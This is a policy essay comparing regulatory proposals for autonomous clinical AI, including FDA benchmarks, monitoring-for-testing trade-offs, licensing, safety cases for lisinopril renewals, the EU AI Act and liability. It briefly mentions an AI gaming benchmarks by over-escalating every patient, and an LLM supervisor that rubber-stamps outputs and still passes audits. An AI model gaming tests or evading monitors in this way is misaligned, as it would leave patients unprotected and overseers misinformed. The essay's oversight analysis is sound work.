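Legion Health's contract in Utah states how many disagreements with physicians would keep its software from moving to the next stage, and Utah's newer prescribing pilots return to full review after a severe injury. National regulators, medical bodies and scholars have proposed broader conditions for autonomy, usually in less detail. A condition that relies on monitoring should state which results would permit more autonomy and which would require withdrawing it, because otherwise a company could monitor its AI as required and never have to change anything.

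### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or sound). Comments closed on 19 October. The paper proposes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

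The FDA would rank software by how independently it acts, from offering general information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Among the agency's examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Developers would need more evidence for a higher-ranked function, but Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much.

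Testing before release would resemble how medicine assesses clinicians. The developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, because testing the underlying LLM wouldn't show how the product behaves. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as with stored patient data, in shadow mode or in a prospective trial. The benchmarks address some weaknesses found in earlier experiments. They count both false confidence and escalating too many patients as safety failures, so an AI couldn't pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. An agent would also have to stop and wait for a human before any irreversible action.

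### Less testing in return for more monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the developer monitors the product more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring under consideration: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples, and watching for drift.

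Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, has campaigned since 2024 for monitoring after release in place of studies before it. It argues that a study before release measures one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would save money under this arrangement, but the point about versions is sound for software that changes every few months.

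The exchange might never happen. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA made a similar offer in older guidance and has been reluctant to honour it. The agency does already allow something comparable on a small scale, in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive describes how participating companies collect data from real use while exempt from authorisation before release. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

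A regulator that relies on monitoring could roughly estimate how many serious errors an AI would make before being suspended. Suppose clinicians audit one decision in ten, and the FDA suspends the AI as soon as they find a serious error. On average, ten serious errors will have happened by then, whether the AI makes one in every 100 decisions or one in every 10,000. The error rate affects only how long this takes. At 50 decisions a day, it would take 20 days at the higher rate and five and a half years at the lower. To reduce the ten errors to two, clinicians would have to audit half of all decisions.

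So the exchange is reasonable where ten errors would be tolerable, as with acne creams, but not where they could mean ten deaths. The FDA asks about it in general terms, but the answer has to depend on the task and on the share of decisions that clinicians audit.

It also matters who does the auditing, because until someone accepts the job, a developer can promise audits that nobody carries out. The FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide the work. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations, wrote to the agency about monitoring in December 2025 (AHA (2025)). According to 24x7, the association argued that gaps remain in monitoring devices after deployment and called for risk-based monitoring.

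### How the FDA might evaluate an AI supervisor

Another of the FDA's 26 questions is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. The agency also wants whoever grades a device's test results to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model, including when the grader is an LLM. This is stricter than the practice in several designs described earlier, which used one company's model for both roles.

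An independent supervisor can still miss errors. In 2024 Innolitics proposed to the FDA that engineers and radiologists audit an LLM judge, which would pass if they accepted more than 95% of its verdicts, and that a second model check the judge. A judge that approves everything could pass this test, as it could meet ADVOCATE's accuracy target, so the FDA should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of error. It would also need to set a minimum sensitivity for keeping a supervisor in its role, because below that level the AI it supervises would be working almost unwatched.

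### Predetermined change control plans

Predetermined change control plans already make permission to release an update depend on test results. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each brings. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer needs no new application to release an update that passes those tests. Covington reports that these plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

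For the lisinopril agent, a plan might let the developer install a new LLM if the model refuses all 300 unsafe renewals in a sealed test set and no more than 5% of safe ones. By the rule of three, a model that refuses all 300 could still miss 1% of similar unsafe cases. The plan could also require the developer to restore the old version if audits find more errors after the update.

These plans suit updates that the manufacturer chooses and can describe in advance. If an LLM's supplier changes the model without notice, the device may change before anyone tests it. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect this. Innolitics suggests rerunning the same test every night and having a contract that fixes the model version. The contract is the better protection, since a nightly test can detect a change only after the new version has been used on patients.

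A plan is also a poor way to grant autonomy. It normally has to keep a device within its authorised use, so letting the device act without clinician approval would probably require a new application. A manufacturer can therefore have numerical rules for replacing its LLM without having any for removing clinician approval.

### Human oversight and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats most AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight should be effective and match the system's risk and autonomy. The article does not require anyone to approve each medical decision, so a human on the loop could satisfy it.

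Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Medical device makers may build this into the safety monitoring that European device law already requires. Other articles require a hospital to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and require the maker to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

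None of these duties applied to makers of AI medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted applies them from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop the duties from applying directly to medical devices and rely mainly on device law.

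Unlike the FDA's discussion paper, the Act specifies who must act. But it lets the maker decide what counts as a decline in performance. A hospital could also give a trained employee a stop button, as Article 14 allows, but no information that would show when to press it.

### Licensing an AI like a clinician

Some scholars think device law is the wrong model. In November 2025 Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argued in JAMA Internal Medicine for licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. According to Medical Dialogues, they reason that the FDA's framework suits tools with narrow, well-defined tasks and doesn't fit a model that can discuss any disease. They point out that doctors also face an unlimited range of cases, which medicine handles through examinations, supervised training, a defined scope of practice and discipline.

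Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in JAMA in spring 2026. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, summarises their definition of autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide on care "independently, without per-case clinician review". In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how a licence would work for an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

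1. The AI scores at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, like a doctor in residency, while clinicians review its cases. It must perform adequately over a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for that setting and a defined scope, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone.
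4. It renews the licence every one or two years and remains under continuous monitoring.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which Congress would have to create, would certify the AI. Developer fees would fund the office, and its decisions would bind the states. The clinic would still have to validate the AI on its own patients, because the vendor's good results may not carry over to them, as the Epic sepsis model showed.

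Bergman's main argument is that only AI that works with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because AI that assists clinicians can only extend the capacity of those a country already has.

The examination is the only step with a definite pass mark, but it is probably the least informative, since passing doesn't show that an AI recognises when it needs help. Human candidates also have ordinary abilities that the examination doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. The supervised period would provide better evidence, but its value depends on the number of patients. After 500 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 0.6%.

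The supervised period is also in tension with the later JAMA article, in which Emanuel argues that clinicians make care worse when they correct an AI that outperforms them. If he is right, clinicians' disagreements with the AI are a poor measure of its errors, and the supervised period should be judged on patients' outcomes.

Discipline is a harder problem because when a regulator suspends a licensed AI, every clinic using it loses its service on the same day. A suspended doctor's patients can usually see another doctor, but the clinic in Bergman's example has few doctors left to take over. Regulators would be under pressure to leave a doubtful system running. A licence for such a clinic should therefore depend on a tested fallback, such as a telehealth service that has agreed to accept its patients.

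Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with licences should set clear standards and not let developers set the terms. Neither he nor Bergman says in the interview what result would end a licence between renewals.

### A safety case for renewing lisinopril

Liu and Liu propose two documents that could fill this gap. An automation scope of practice records what the software may do and under what conditions, like the list of operations a hospital permits a surgeon to perform. The autonomy safety case sets out the evidence for granting that authority and the risks that remain. If a condition the safety case relies on no longer holds, the system should withhold an action, drop to a lower level of autonomy or stop.

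Suppose a group of clinics wants its software to renew lisinopril at A3 and expects 50 renewals a day. All the figures here are illustrative. The scope might allow a 90-day renewal at the existing dose if:

- the patient is an adult who has taken that dose for at least a year
- the laboratory record shows, within the past 12 months, stable kidney function and potassium no higher than 5.0 millimoles per litre
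- the patient is not pregnant, has never had swelling of the face or throat on the drug, and takes no salt substitute, supplement or other medicine that raises potassium

The safety case would claim that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of these renewals are serious errors, meaning that a physician with the full record would have refused them because of a risk of serious harm. To support the claim, physicians assess 1,600 renewals that the software proposes while working at A2. They open the laboratory record and decide on each renewal before seeing the software's answer. The software may move to A3 if they find no more than one serious error.

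A test that requires no errors in 1,000 renewals would support the same claim with less work, but it would reject more good software. A system that makes one serious error per 2,000 renewals would pass this test about 61% of the time and the 1,600-renewal test about 81% of the time.

After the move to A3, physicians audit one renewal in five. The case would also state who does what when something goes wrong:

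| Event | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory result is missing or an answer falls outside the scope | Withhold that renewal and send it to a clinician | The software |
| An audit or report confirms one serious error | Return to A2 until someone finds and corrects the cause | The physician on duty |
| The CUSUM chart for lesser failures reaches its alarm level | Return to A2 | The physician on duty |
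| The supplier changes the LLM | Return to A2 until the new version passes the stored tests | The software |
| Laboratory results appear under the wrong patient's name | Suspend all renewals | Anyone on duty |
| Physicians find at most one serious error in 1,600 new cases | Return to A3 | The clinics' safety committee |

The software would hold the renewal for the 68-year-old man in the first example, because his last blood test measured only cholesterol. It could still miss a patient whose potassium was normal ten months ago and who has since started using a salt substitute without mentioning it. To measure this remaining risk, the clinics could invite 300 randomly chosen patients for a potassium test after their renewals. Even if none had a dangerous result, the true rate could still be 1%.

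Auditing ten renewals a day for five minutes each takes 50 minutes. Reviewing all 50 renewals that carefully would take just over four hours, but a clinician who spent 30 seconds on each would finish in 25 minutes. Auditing therefore saves time only compared with careful review. The clinics would also need to have those four hours of clinicians' time available whenever the software returned to A2.

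The weakness of any safety case is that its writers usually want the system approved. If they never thought of salt substitutes, their argument could look complete without mentioning them. An outside reviewer should be paid, preferably by someone other than the developer, to look for omissions. Liu and Liu also want independent researchers to examine whether different people would classify the same system the same way, how much work the method takes and whether it improves care.

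Even if the claim of 3 in 1,000 is true, the clinics could issue about 55 seriously mistaken renewals a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many mistakes their clinicians make now.

### Comparison with the care patients now receive

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses health technology for the organisations that buy it, brought together health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal officials in November 2025. PHTI reports that participants wanted to compare autonomous AI with the care local patients actually get. Only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control, and some people would get no treatment without an AI.

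This is a fair standard for the decision as a whole. If a man must choose between an automatic renewal and three weeks without his tablets, comparing the software with an ideal physician is of little use to him. But the standard can also favour clinicians. If his usual doctor would have ordered a potassium test, the software must do at least as well.

The comparison is harder for rare errors. Distinguishing a serious error rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5% requires about 15,600 patients in each group. Blood pressure control is much easier to compare, so a study might show a clear benefit while leaving the rate of serious harm uncertain. PHTI's participants therefore also asked for safety floors, minimum standards that would become stricter if harmful events increased. This is a rule for reducing autonomy, but the participants did not give a figure for it.

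PHTI also describes a method for assessing principles instead of particular model versions. For blood pressure, a regulator or purchaser would define "safe medication adjustment", require more evidence for more autonomous tools, and monitor results almost in real time, perhaps with AI. A company that had shown its dose-adjustment logic to be safe could reuse it in later products and update the underlying models without a full new application. This could work well for fixed rules, but if the product also contains an LLM, a new version of the LLM may give the unchanged rules the wrong potassium result.

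The most serious objection concerns fairness. PHTI notes that poorly funded health systems might accept weaker evidence because their current care is worse. Poor patients would then receive the least-tested AI in the places least able to monitor it. A national minimum safety standard would limit this, but participants disagreed about how much evidence to require and whether to start with low-risk patients or those who stand to gain the most.

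### The American Medical Association and the state medical boards

The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) accepts that medicine must change with technology, but treats the profession's core responsibilities as permanent. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rejects the licensing proposals with its subtitle, "Not AI".

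On a strict reading, no monitoring result would ever permit an AI to decide alone. The AMA's later guidance on agents seems more open to evidence. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports its basic principle that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. The guidance also includes four questions on matters such as which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. These are the right subjects, but two hospitals could answer all four questions conscientiously and choose very different performance thresholds.

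The best argument against the AMA's position comes from studies of per-case review. In the Google study, physicians' edits made the AI's diagnosis worse more often than better. If physician oversight is valuable, the AMA should name the tasks where review prevents more harm than it causes, and accept less oversight elsewhere. AMA members have a financial interest in remaining necessary, but they may still be right that a written case differs from a sick patient.

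The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American physicians. In December 2026 it called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, says the aim is to hold clinical AI to physician-level standards. The federation can't impose its recommendations, but Landi says they could have major implications for developers if state boards adopt them. Utah's medical board has only an advisory role in the prescribing pilots, so a state might need to change its law before its board could suspend an AI.

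Holding clinical AI to physician-level standards would not by itself ensure close supervision, because medical boards rely heavily on complaints to learn about bad doctors. Patients are unlikely to complain about an error that nobody has traced to the software. To supervise an AI properly, boards would need regular access to its logs and audits, and staff who can analyse them.

### Liability when nobody approved the decision

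PHTI's participants observed that, in the past, the clinician in control has been liable for the use of most medical technologies. This arrangement doesn't work when no clinician approved the case. The participants suggested that developers may have to accept liability for what their autonomous systems do, as the maker of IDx-DR already does by contract.

The AMA published a liability framework in late October. According to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, it sets out how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. Dividing responsibility makes sense because different parties control different risks. For example, a developer controls the model, while a hospital decides whether to connect it to laboratory records. But if the division is vague, an injured patient may have to sue everyone involved while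 the defendants blame one another.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from defective software even if it wasn't negligent. The patient still has to show a defect and a causal link, although courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases.

Liability also gives developers a reason to find their AI's errors early. Without it, they have little reason to fund audits. But liable developers may prefer not to create records that a patient's lawyer could use. Regulators could counter this by making logs and outside audits compulsory.

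### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals. Entries about American liability and the FDA's power to suspend a product reflect existing law.

| Proposal | Evidence before use | Monitoring after | Who may suspend | Who is liable | Numerical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation | Repeat benchmarks, sampled reviews, drift checks | FDA or the maker | Decided under injury law | None |
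| Change control plan | Tests for each planned update | As the plan specifies | FDA or the maker | Decided under injury law | Set for each update |
| EU AI Act | Assessment before sale | Maker's written plan | Maker, hospital or authorities | Maker of a defective product, under separate law | None |
| Licence (Bergman and co-authors) | Examinations, supervised practice | Continuous, with renewal every 1–2 years | Presumably the new federal office | Unsettled, though the clinic has duties | Median human examination score |
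| Safety case (Liu and Liu) | Evidence from the actual setting | Checks that the supporting conditions still hold | People named in the case | Decided under injury law | Set for each task |
| AMA | Evidence for clinical functions | Continued good performance | Physicians keep oversight | Divided among the parties | Left to those who apply the framework |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Physician-level standards | Tighter oversight | State boards, where the law allows | Calls for clearer accountability | Left to the states |
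| PHTI workshop | Comparison with current local care | Patient outcomes, partly through AI | Unsettled | Perhaps the developer | Safety floors without figures |

A national body could require every developer to state two figures before release, one at which review can be reduced further and one at which that reduction must be reversed, and to name the person who must act on the second. It has good reason to let the figures differ by task, since an error rate that is harmless for acne cream could be disastrous for blood thinners. Utah already imposes part of this requirement on Legion Health, so it is practical for at least one narrow task. The regulator would still have to judge whether the figures are strict enough. It would also have to refuse requests to relax them once results are in, when a company with a popular product will push hardest for changes.
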